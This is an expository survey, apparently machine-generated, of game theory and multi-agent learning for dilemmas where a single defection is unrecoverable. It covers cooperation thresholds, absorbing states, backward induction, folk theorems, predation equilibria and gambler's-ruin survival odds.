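# Learned cooperation in games where a single defection is unrecoverable

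## What makes a defection unrecoverable

In game theory, a player cooperates by making a choice that helps the group but leaves the player worse off, and defects by taking a larger immediate gain that harms the group. Most research on how artificial agents learn to cooperate uses games that repeat or restart, where players can punish a defector, forgive one, or begin again. A smaller and more scattered body of work covers games in which a single defection can do permanent damage.

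The simplest game of that kind has two players who choose at the same moment, round after round:

| Choices in the round | Payoffs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | Another round |
| One defects | 5 to the defector, 0 to the cooperator | Neither earns anything again |
| Both defect | 1 each | Neither earns anything again |

Without the right-hand column, this is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Robert Axelrod used in his 1984 book on the subject. A single round is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the round's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and it gives each player 1 instead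 of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

Those payoffs create two separate motives to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls them greed (5 beats 3) and fear (1 beats 0), and requires only one of them for a dilemma. Its definition therefore includes the stag hunt, which the stricter definition above excludes. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so fear is the only reason to defect.

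Once rounds follow one another, players have to weigh later income against income now. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Mathematically it makes little difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, whether that number stands for impatience or for the chance that another round takes place at all. At 0.9, an endless run of 3s is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which comes to 30. At 0.5 it comes to 6. A lone defector in the game above collects 5 and the account closes. (How patient players must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium depends on more than this comparison, since each also has to guess what the other will do.)

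The rule about permanent loss makes this a stochastic game, one in which the players' choices can change the game they play next. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) defines such a game by its players, its states, the actions open to each player in each state, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and the payoffs. Theorists call these games stochastic even when every transition is certain. The example has two states, live and dead. The game stays live as long as both players cooperate, and any defection moves it permanently to dead.

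Dead is an absorbing state, meaning that players can never leave it. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) formally defines an absorbing state as one where the next state is the same with probability 1, whatever anyone does, and reserves the name "absorbing game" for games where every state but one is absorbing. The example is one. An absorbing state need not be bad, since it could give a payoff of 3 every round forever. Ruin is an absorbing state in which the players concerned earn little or nothing. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, models ruin as a boundary beyond which the future has no value, and gives sovereign default, political collapse, liquidation and the exhaustion of productive capacity as real-world cases.

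### What repetition normally does

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma without the fatal rule, a player can respond to a defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then withdraws cooperation temporarily or permanently. The harshest trigger strategy is Grim, which *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) defines as cooperating until the first defection and defecting forever after. A player who defects against Grim gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round.

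Harshness has a price when players slip. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each do the wrong thing one time in a hundred. A single slip sets off a long chain in which they take turns defecting, and over a long game their average income drifts to what random play would earn, 2.25 a round with these payoffs, well short of 3. Hence the interest in forgiveness. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. After one stray defection both players defect once, see that they have matched, and go back to cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections outright. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts that share at 25% for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though the formula printed beside it gives a third.)

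When a single defection is fatal, nearly all the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in ordinary repeated games stop working, because retaliation, forgiveness and apology all need a later round. The strategies also become indistinguishable. Tit-for-tat, Grim, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation all cooperate as long as both players always have, and they differ only in how they act after a defection, when the fatal game leaves no meaningful choice. Even rare slips are dangerous. Two players who each err one time in a hundred have only about a 37% chance of getting through fifty rounds, although a 99% cooperation rate would look excellent in an ordinary repeated game.

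The deterrent survives. A player who looks ahead can see that defecting forfeits every later round, much as it would against Grim. The differences are that the loss is total, the victim suffers it too, and nobody has to carry out the threat or can decide to drop it. The philosophical literature has long had a version of the fatal game, the centipede game, in which two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack and play stops as soon as somebody takes two. The encyclopedia derives it from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with alternating moves and a payoff of zero for mutual defection, by restricting both players to strategies that never forgive, as Grim does.

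### Collapse, elimination and stuck learners

Researchers use "irreversible" for at least three different things, and only two of them are ruin.

One way a defection can be unrecoverable is collapse, after which no player receives further payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection leads, with probability *q*, to a state where no further profitable interaction is possible. The game in the table has the same structure with *q* set to 1. In some similar games, players can do themselves a lot of harm but can also repair it. In Hilbe and colleagues' "timeout" version, defection suspends the game and play later resumes. In a game from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), any defection moves the pair to a degraded state with lower benefits, and mutual cooperation restores the better one.

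Unlike a collapse, elimination removes one player while the others carry on, and it can benefit the survivor. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other; two hits remove a rival from play. The hit itself earns neither side anything, but the shooter has the apples to itself until the rival returns after a set number of time steps. Gathering as published therefore has a long timeout rather than elimination. If the removal were permanent, one successful attack would ruin its victim and leave the attacker better off, which is nearly the reverse of the incentive in a collapse.

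Some learners settle into defection and stay there even though the game would let them recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which evolution usually "led irreversibly" to unconditional defection, although the prisoner's dilemma they used still allowed cooperation. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) shows how a copying rule can create such a trap. Its players copy their neighbours, and for a wide range of payoffs no defector ever becomes a cooperator again, so defection spreads and persists. Universal cooperation is also an absorbing state of this process, because a population of cooperators contains no defector to copy. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) let players occasionally switch to a random strategy,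 and with that change no make-up of the population is absorbing.

A quick way to tell a stuck population from a ruined one is to imagine replacing all the players with fresh cooperators. If the new players would earn 3 a round, the game still worked and the original learners were stuck. If they would earn nothing, or if a player's place in the game no longer exists, the population was ruined.

### Four questions to ask of any study

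In the table, a single defection can cause ruin. If a round containing a defection is fatal with a probability *q* of 1 in 100, a pair would get through a hundred such rounds on average before the fatal one, though the first could also be the last. In many other games no single act is fatal. A common-pool resource such as a fishery regrows if its users harvest lightly and empties only after sustained overuse. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group loses its savings when its members' contributions together fall short of a target. Players in such games can often see the stock shrinking or the deadline approaching and change their behaviour, and a defector in the early rounds may do no lasting harm. Much of the evidence on "catastrophic" defection comes from games like these, so applying it to the one-strike case requires care.

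The damage a defection can do depends on how many rounds remain, because ruin destroys only the rounds that would have followed it. With ten rounds to play, a defection in the table's game puts at risk up to 27 points of each player's later income (nine rounds at 3 points each). In the last round it puts nothing at risk, so the fatal rule has no effect. It also matters what the players know about when the game will end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one with a fixed number of rounds that both players know at the start and one with an arbitrary number. A third common design ends the game by chance. If another round follows with probability 0.9, players can expect ten rounds on average, counting the present one, and they never know whether they are in the last.

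Training by trial and error ordinarily resets the environment to its starting state when an episode ends, whatever happened in it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps. In the work of Leibo and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and training runs to 40 million, which makes 40,000 fresh starts. An agent trained this way can ruin itself thousands of times and learn from each one, because ruin within an episode does it almost no harm once the episode ends.

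Resets are hard to do without because learners explore by trying actions at random to find out what rewards they bring. If two agents in the fatal game each acted at random one time in ten and otherwise always cooperated, about one round in ten would end in ruin. A separate line of research tries to train agents without resets. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023), if an episode passes without a reset, the next one starts where it ended. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent stuck in an irreversible state has to call on an outsider, such as a human supervisor, to put it back. But this research deals with a single agent, so it doesn't cover damage caused by a second player's defection.

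The loss from an unrecoverable defection can fall on both players, on the victim alone, or on the defector alone. In the table's game both players lose, though not equally, since a lone defector gets 5 from the fatal round and the cooperator gets 0. Permanent removal in Gathering would put the whole loss on the victim. The loss fell on the defector in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), where pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more, and it raised only the chooser's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone who plays safe in that design may just be prudent. In the table's game, a cooperator who fears ruin protects the other player's income as well as their own, so an observer can't tell whether they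 are acting out of prudence or concern for the other player.

### What "learned" covers

Three different processes produce the agents in this literature. In one of them, reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards it receives to adjust its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After every move, it shifts the relevant estimate towards the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. In the fatal game, no further payoffs follow a defection, so the estimate for defecting on a cooperator approaches 5, while the estimate for cooperating can keep rising as long as the partner also cooperates. The drawback is that this kind of agent learns the consequences of defection by defecting.

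In evolutionary models, players change strategy by copying others instead of learning from their own experience. In the version Hilbe and colleagues use, every member of a population plays every other, and then one randomly chosen player compares its payoff with another's and may copy that player's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the role model's lead in payoff and β sets how much payoffs matter. With β at 1, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance and no lead gives 50%. Each match begins in the good state, so two players who ruin their game score badly but have an intact game again by the next comparison. Their low payoffs make their strategies less likely to be copied, so over time ruin removes the strategies but not the players.

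Language models already have habits from training when they start a game. Developers pretrain them to predict text, then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers who test a model in a prisoner's dilemma usually leave its weights unchanged, so during play it can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Its first move depends on its earlier training, which very probably included a lot of writing about this exact game. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2018 returned 49,600 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of that writing assumes there will be a next round. Whether habits learned from it suit a game without one is an empirical question, and the model may never have played a ruined game during training that it could learn from.

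Any of these agents can be trained or tested in self-play, where copies of one agent fill every position in the game. Self-play is easy to run and gives clean comparisons, but the copies share the same conventions and blind spots, so an agent that never defects in self-play may still fail to cooperate in its first round with an unfamiliar agent.

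## What equilibrium theory predicts

Equilibrium theory assumes that players already understand the game and identifies pairs of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone. The result is a benchmark for studying learners. If well-informed players could not sustain cooperation in some game, an agent that does is cooperating for another reason, such as habit or never having found out that defection pays.

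Published work on ruin and absorbing states covers games closely related to the one in the table, but not that exact game, so the thresholds for that game were newly calculated from its rules using textbook methods.

### How patient the players must be

Game theorists label the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma *T* for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation, *P* for the punishment of mutual defection and *S* for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. In the table they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The fatal game adds *L*, the payoff per round after ruin, which is 0 in the table.

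Suppose the other player will cooperate for as long as the game is live. A player who does the same earns *R* in every round, which comes to *R*/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects now earns *T* once and *L* in every later round, a total of *T* + δ*L*/(1 − δ). Planning to defect later can't beat both of these, because every live round offers the same choice as the present one. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

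δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *L*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 0, the threshold is 0.4. If δ is the chance of another round, players at the threshold expect fewer than two rounds, including the current one, yet this is enough to deter them from defecting.

In an ordinary repeated game against Grim, *P* replaces *L* in the formula because a punished defector gets 1 a round, and the threshold is 0.5. Surprisingly, by this measure permanent ruin deters defection only slightly better than permanent punishment. The bigger difference is that ruin is automatic, whereas a victim playing Grim may be tempted to resume cooperating.

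Whether the threat of ruin deters defection depends on *L*. If ruined players lose 5 a round, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough to deter them. If they still receive 2 a round, it must be at least 0.67, and if they receive 3, no discount factor below 1 is enough. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, derive the same expression from an evolutionary model. Their players have the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but can end the partnership between rounds, after which each receives *z* a round alone. A population of conditional cooperators, who leave after any defection, can resist a few defectors if the chance of surviving to the next round exceeds 2/(5 − *z*). When *z* is 0, this threshold is again 0.4.

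### What a player must believe about the partner

All of this assumed that the other player cooperates. If the other player is about to defect, ruin comes at the end of the round whatever anyone does about it, and the only open question is whether to leave with 1 or with 0. Defecting is then the better choice. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two plans compare as follows:

| | The other keeps cooperating | The other defects now |
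|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 30 | 0 |
| Defect now | 5 | 1 |

This game is a stag hunt. Ruin removes greed as a motive to defect, since getting 5 by defecting against a cooperator is no longer better than cooperating. Fear remains a motive, because against a defector, defecting still yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Making ruin worse doesn't change this, because a player facing a defector incurs *L* whether they cooperate or defect.

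How much trust does cooperation need? Let *p* be the probability that the partner will cooperate now and keep cooperating. With *L* at 0, cooperating is worth *pR*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*)*S* and defecting is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. The two are equal at:

*p* = (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + *R*/(1 − δ) − *T*]

At a discount factor of 0.9, the break-even belief is 1/26, or about 0.04, so a player who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the partner is a cooperator should cooperate. The break-even belief rises to 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.4, the player has to be certain that the partner is a cooperator.

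Ordinary repetition also produces a stag hunt if the only options are Grim and constant defection, so the conversion isn't peculiar to ruin. Ruin does lower the trust required. But the figure of 0.04 flatters cooperation, because it assumes that a partner who cooperates once will do so for ever. Suppose instead that the partner cooperates with the same probability *p* in every round, independently of the past. Cooperating throughout is then worth *pR*/(1 − δ*p*) when *S* is 0, and the break-even values are far higher:

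| Discount factor | Fatal game, partner either always cooperates or defects at once | Ordinary game, partner plays either Grim or constant defection | Fatal game, partner decides afresh each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Uncertainty about a partner's type does little harm because the first round reveals it, but uncertainty that recurs every round does a lot of harm, whether it comes from the partner's intentions or from accidental mistakes.

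The trust required also depends on what defectors earn from each other. In Khodarinova and Webb's model, a victim has to choose to leave, and two defectors stay together, each earning 1 a round. With *z* at 0 and a survival chance of 0.9, their equations imply that conditional cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than about 29% of the population. In the fatal game the threshold is 4%, because two defectors who meet earn 1 each in total instead of 10.

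The model favours cooperation most when living alone is tolerable. If *z*, the payoff per round for living alone, is between 1 and 3 and partnerships tend to last, conditional cooperation is the only stable outcome for a range of values. In that range, loners do better than pairs of defectors but worse than cooperators. Above 3, everybody ends up alone. Below 1, a population can still get stuck in defection, and with a high survival chance it can settle into either cooperation or defection, depending on where it starts. Ruin, which pays 0 per round, belongs to this last case. An exit that pays slightly more than mutual defection therefore does more to get a population out of defection than a disastrous one.

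All these figures rest on the assumption that *L* is a property of the game. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation–Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that the modeller usually makes it up. The game no longer generates payoffs after an irreversible failure, so the modeller can assign zero income or a large penalty, and the choice affects how strategies rank. Kirk proposes ranking strategies first by their survival prospects and comparing payoffs only between those with equal prospects.

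In the table's game, that ranking removes the fear motive. If the partner is about to defect, both choices lead to certain ruin and rank equally, but if the partner is about to cooperate, only cooperating avoids ruin. Cooperating is therefore never the worse choice, and any chance that the partner will cooperate makes it strictly better. A very large penalty has nearly the same effect. With *L* at −10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the break-even belief drops below 1%.

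Kirk derives this ranking from three formal requirements and argues that it is not an assumption about anyone's preferences. But the first requirement, that changing the payoffs after failure must leave the ranking unchanged, comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a ranking that ignores how bad ruin is can't trade ruin off against anything. The ranking also rules out accepting even a tiny extra risk of ruin for an enormous gain. Few people or firms behave that way, and neither does a reinforcement learner that maximises its expected total reward.

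### When both players know the last round

With an endless future the fatal rule helps cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, it can make things much worse.

The fatal game is simple to analyse. A strategy for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma has to cover every possible history of play, and the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* puts the number of strategies in the five-round version at more than two billion for each player. In the five-round fatal game, each player has only six meaningfully different strategies, which are to defect for the first time in one of the five rounds or never to defect.

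In the last round the fatal rule has no effect, so both players defect and get *P*. Now take the round before. If both cooperate, each gets *R* now and *P* in the last round. A player who defects on a cooperator gets *T* now and *L* afterwards. Without discounting, cooperation can hold in that round only if:

*R* + *P* ≥ *T* + *L*

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields a total of 4 and defecting yields 5, so both players defect. The same comparison applies to the round before, since surviving that round again leads only to a round of mutual defection. The argument repeats back to the first round, where both players defect and ruin themselves.

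If the payoff for mutual defection is 2.5 instead of 1, cooperating in the second-to-last round yields a total of 5.5 and defecting yields 5, so cooperation can hold. It is easier to sustain in earlier rounds because the players have more to lose. The condition can also be written as *T* − *R* ≤ *P* − *L*. The gain from defecting must not exceed the loss from ruin, and by the second-to-last round the players can lose only one round of mutual defection. Oddly, a higher payoff for mutual defection therefore supports cooperation, because it gives the players more reason to avoid ruin before the last round.

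The ordinary finite game has no such escape. Its last round pays *P* whatever happened earlier, so the comparison is *R* + *P* against *T* + *P*, and in a prisoner's dilemma that always fails. Over ten rounds the predictions are:

| Ten rounds, end known to both | Equilibrium play | Total for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, *P* = 1 | Both defect every round | 10 |
| Fatal game, *P* = 1 | Both defect in round one | 1 |
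| Ordinary game, *P* = 2.5 | Both defect every round | 25 |
| Fatal game, *P* = 2.5 | Both cooperate until the last round, or both defect in round one | 29.5 or 2.5 |

The last row still contains a stag hunt, and cooperating requires more confidence in the partner as the end approaches. With ten rounds left, a player needs to believe there is at least about a 9% chance that the partner will cooperate until the last round. With two rounds left, the minimum is 83%.

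Benoit and Krishna had already shown in 1985 that cooperation can survive in a finite game without ruin when each player's payoff differs between equilibria of the single-round game. Players can then promise the better equilibrium in the final rounds as a reward for cooperating and threaten the worse one as punishment. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so cooperation unravels. *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) showed that a changing state can make up for the lack of a second equilibrium. In its example, players move between three states, each a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 4 and mutual defection yields 2, 1 or −2 depending on the state. The players cooperate for most of the game, then defect through the closing rounds in the state where mutual defection yields 2. If someone defects early, the players spend the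 closing rounds in the state where it yields 1. As the game gets longer, the average payoff approaches 4.

The fatal game with *P* at 2.5 relies on the same principle, because reaching the last round is worth 2.5 to survivors and nothing to ruined players. In Marlats's example, however, a defection does no permanent damage. The loss is smaller, and the players can still act afterwards.

The unravelling depends on both players knowing which round is last and expecting each other to reason backward from it. If a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, there is no known last round to reason from, and the 0.4 threshold applies again. A training environment with a fixed number of rounds and one with a random number can therefore give players opposite incentives, even if their average length is the same.

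### Absorbing games without a fixed end

Backward reasoning can rule out cooperation even in an endless fatal game. Suppose both players expect to defect in round 50, which makes it the last round for them. Cooperating in round 49 brings 3 now and at most 1 later, less than the 5 from defecting, so they defect in round 49 instead. The same logic applies to every earlier round, however distant the expected defection. With the table's payoffs, and leaving out strategies that randomise, the only equilibrium outcomes are therefore permanent cooperation and ruin in round one. In an ordinary repeated game, by contrast, two players could agree to defect on each other every fiftieth round and cooperate otherwise.

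Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, note that absorbing states "can support various sorts of backwards induction arguments" with no real counterpart in infinitely repeated games. They add that any one-shot game is the first period of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. A game where a single defection is unrecoverable can thus resemble a one-shot game, an infinitely repeated game, or something in between, depending on how players expect each other to behave.

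Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let some choices fix every later payoff. He proved that the game's value, the amount one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to, approaches a limit as the number of rounds grows. If both players have the same information, the endless game also has a value, equal to that limit. A very long zero-sum game of this kind is therefore a good guide to an endless one, but this doesn't hold for the fatal game. With the table's payoffs, each player gets a total of 1 from ten thousand rounds with a known end, while patient players with no known end can get 3 a round for as long as play lasts.

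For games that are not zero-sum, the mathematical work has concentrated on whether equilibria exist. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2022) summarises the results. If players discount the future, every absorbing game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in which each player uses the same probabilities in every live round. If players care only about their long-run average, theorists have proved that games with two or three players have approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. In 2022 the paper still listed the case of four or more players as a major open problem.

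In the table's game, however, defecting at once is always such an equilibrium, so a theorem that guarantees one exists gives no reason to expect cooperation.

*Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (Murhekar and Sharma, 2023) introduces games that superficially resemble the fatal game. Two players choose from the same list of actions each round, and play stops for good when they pick the same one. For example, a drug dealer chooses where to make a drop while the police choose where to search. The dealer's expected total is the average takings per round divided by the chance of a collision, so a dealer who makes 2 a round and runs a one-in-five risk expects 10. Under mild conditions these games have an equilibrium in which both sides randomise with fixed probabilities, and all their equilibria are effectively the same. The dealer wants the game to last and the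 police want to end it, whereas in the fatal game both players want it to last and the obstacle is mistrust. This is why the fatal game has both a good equilibrium and a terrible one.

### What folk theorems assume

The folk theorems are the best-known general results about cooperation between patient players. For repeated games, they show, roughly, that any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. The proofs use strategies that make a player's later payoffs depend on present behaviour. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the idea to games whose state changes, and concluded that stochastic and repeated games are fundamentally alike when players are very patient.

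That likeness depends on the players being able to reverse the effects of past actions. Marlats sets out Dutta's three assumptions. The long-run average payoffs that players can reach must be the same from every starting state, and so must each player's long-run minimax payoff. The set of reachable payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players, so the group can lower one player's payoff without lowering everyone's in proportion.

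The game in the table meets only the second of these assumptions. The first fails because the players can average 3 each from the live state but only 0 from the dead state. The second holds because either player can cause ruin and so hold the other to a long-run average of 0 in both states. The third fails because the 5 that a lone defector collects has no effect on the long-run average, so both players end up with the same average, somewhere between 0 and 3. A player therefore can't punish a defector without being punished equally.

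Later versions of the theorem still require that the starting state stop mattering. Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any given state. In one of their examples, the state is each firm's know-how, which tends to rise with sales and fade through "organizational forgetting". Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) assume more directly that the set of equilibrium payoffs in the limit of extreme patience is the same from every initial state. Both papers cover games in which players see only noisy public signals of each other's actions.

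Yamamoto (2018), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, explains that the requirement lets players reward and punish each other flexibly through later payoffs. If an early move can fix those payoffs permanently, players can no longer adjust them. An absorbing state therefore violates the requirement, but damage that players can repair need not. In the game by Geng and colleagues, mutual cooperation restores a degraded state, so players can reach the same long-run averages from either state.

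Slow state changes can limit what is possible in equilibrium, even when the players can always undo them. Peski and Wiseman, in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games with Infrequent State Changes*, shorten the time between moves while keeping the pace of state changes and the players' discounting of time fixed. Each state then lasts long enough to matter to the players, and some payoffs that look individually rational may no longer be possible in equilibrium.

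A game that the folk theorems don't cover can still have a cooperative equilibrium, as the 0.4 threshold shows. But players lose the wide range of other arrangements that ordinary repetition makes possible, including unequal bargains, taking turns, and punishments that fit the offence.

### When one player can ruin the other

In the cases so far, ruin hits both players. If it removes only one, patience can become a reason to attack rather than to cooperate.

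Milnor and Shapley (1956), in *On Games of Survival*, analysed two players with limited resources who repeat a zero-sum game until one of them has nothing left. They proved that optimal strategies exist and used the chance of survival to measure what resources are worth. According to Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, Rubinstein and Rosenthal's *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (1984) characterised some of the Nash equilibria for players who do not discount the future. These players regard the other's ruin as the best possible outcome and their own as the worst, so they prefer ruining the other to surviving together.

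Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, shows how profit alone can give a firm reason to bankrupt its rival. His firms can cooperate by sharing a market at high prices, or start a price war that ends only in bankruptcy. Their financial strength varies at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to win a war. Suppose a market is worth 10 a year to a monopolist, or 5 a year to each of two firms that share it. A firm with a 60% chance of winning a war can expect 6 a year from starting one, if it is patient enough to disregard the cost of fighting. The weaker firm could offer it 6 a year to keep the peace, but would no longer want to pay once it became the stronger one. The firm that is ahead today can foresee this, so it attacks while it has the advantage.

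Wiseman proves what he calls an anti-folk theorem. When firms are very patient and there are no new entrants, every Nash equilibrium has a price war that begins almost at once and continues until at most one firm is left. His historical example is the New Jersey–Manhattan steamboat trade of 1824–26, in which Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line cut its fare to zero and added a free dinner, and its poorer rival collapsed.

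The theorem applies only if the survivor profits from the other player's ruin. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell to customers at opposite ends of a market and can together earn twice what a monopolist could. A firm that drove out its rival would earn no more than its present share, so his condition for a price war cannot hold. The incentive is even weaker in the table's game, where the survivor of a defection earns nothing.

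Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda found that the threat of ruin can also undermine the punishments that normally support cooperation. In their model, a firm disappears as soon as it makes a loss. The usual penalty for breaking a price agreement is a return to ordinary competition, but at the competitive level of output the more efficient firm may be able to flood the market, bankrupt its rival and take over. Ordinary competition is then stable only if the firms are impatient enough, so a trigger strategy that relies on it fails. They recover a restricted folk theorem by considering only outputs at which neither firm can bankrupt the other without going bankrupt too. Within those limits, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any profits above an adjusted minimum.

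Both results assume that a ruined firm is not replaced. *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989) models a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a new firm immediately replaces any that fails. This makes ruining a rival less tempting, because the new firm may be a more difficult opponent. Firms already close to ruin have little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes them attractive targets for aggression.

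## Evolutionary models and the odds of ruin

Whether a group is ruined depends largely on how much damage it can take, how often its members cause damage, and how long they keep playing. These factors matter whether or not the members understand the game. Evolutionary models add selection, in which players inherit their habits and the habits that keep players alive spread.

### A reserve against ruin

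The basic model is the gambler's ruin. A gambler starts with *i* dollars and bets one dollar a round, with a chance *p* of winning each round and a chance *q* = 1 − *p* of losing it, and stops on reaching a target of *N* dollars or on going broke. Both end points are absorbing states. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, finds the gambler's chances by looking one bet ahead. The chance of success from *i* dollars is *p* times the chance from *i* + 1, plus *q* times the chance from *i* − 1. It follows that each extra dollar in hand adds *q*/*p* times as much to the chance as the dollar before it did, and summing these steps gives:

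chance of reaching *N* before ruin = [1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*] / [1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*]

With even odds the formula doesn't apply and the chance of reaching *N* is *i*/*N*, so a gambler with 5 dollars has a 50% chance of reaching 10. If *p* is 0.55, the chance rises to 73%.

If the gambler has no target and plays forever, ruin is certain when *p* is 0.5 or less. When *p* is above 0.5, the probability of ruin is (*q*/*p*)^*i*, which shrinks quickly as the starting reserve *i* grows. If *p* is 0.55, the probability is about 0.82 with one unit, 0.13 with ten and 0.02 with twenty.

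Sigman applies the result to an insurance company whose reserve grows by a dollar on a day without a claim and shrinks by a dollar on a day with one. The reserve can also represent the number of defections a group can absorb, with each round of full cooperation adding one unit and each round with a defection removing one. A group that starts with twenty units will then probably last forever even if 45% of its rounds contain a defection, so it can learn by trial and error.

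The comforting result depends on letting the reserve grow without limit, and many real reserves can't. A fish stock stops growing when the water can feed no more fish. Suppose the reserve starts full and can never exceed its starting level. Ruin is then certain in the end, and only the waiting time varies:

| Starting reserve | Probability of ruin if the reserve can grow without limit | Average rounds until ruin if it can't exceed its starting level |
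|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 254 |
| 20 | 0.02 | about 2,800 |

All values use *p* = 0.55, and the last column comes from the same one-step-ahead method. The game in which one defection is fatal belongs in the top row on the right. Its players have a reserve of one that cooperation never increases, so they are as exposed after a thousand rounds of cooperation as they were at the start.

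*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. If the risk is one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin is about 63% after ten thousand exposures and above 99% after fifty thousand. The claim is a little too strong as stated, because the gambler with favourable odds and no ceiling can play for ever without being ruined, as each win makes ruin less likely. The claim holds when the risk per round stays constant, as it does in the one-strike game.

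### When one slip is fatal

Accidental defections are more dangerous in larger groups. If each of *N* agents slips with probability ε in a round, and any slip is fatal to the group, the group survives *n* rounds with probability:

(1 − ε)^(*Nn*)

Ten agents that each slip once in 1,000 moves have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a given error rate, the chance of survival depends only on *Nn*, the number of agents times the number of rounds, so doubling either has the same effect. For the same ten agents to have a 99% chance, each could slip only about once in 100,000 moves. Few experiments on cooperation run long enough to distinguish an agent that slips that rarely from one that slips once in 1,000 moves.

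Multiplying the chances together is valid only if slips are independent, meaning that one agent's slip makes no other slip more or less likely, in the same round or later. Modellers usually assume this without much discussion. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) states explicitly that each player independently carries out the wrong action with probability ε. It also describes an older model in which only one of the two players can err in any round, and shows that the two models give the same results when slips are very rare.

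Independence is a doubtful assumption when the agents are copies of one model, because a situation that confuses one copy may well confuse them all. Whether this helps or harms the group depends on how many slips it takes to ruin it. In the extreme case, the ten agents either all slip together or none does. If one slip is fatal, this correlation helps, because the slips are concentrated in fewer rounds, and the chance of surviving 100 rounds rises from 37% to about 90%. But if the group can absorb two defections in a round and only a third is fatal, that tolerance is no help when all ten slip together, and the chance of ruin over 100 rounds rises from about 1 in 84,000 with independent slips to nearly 1 in 10.

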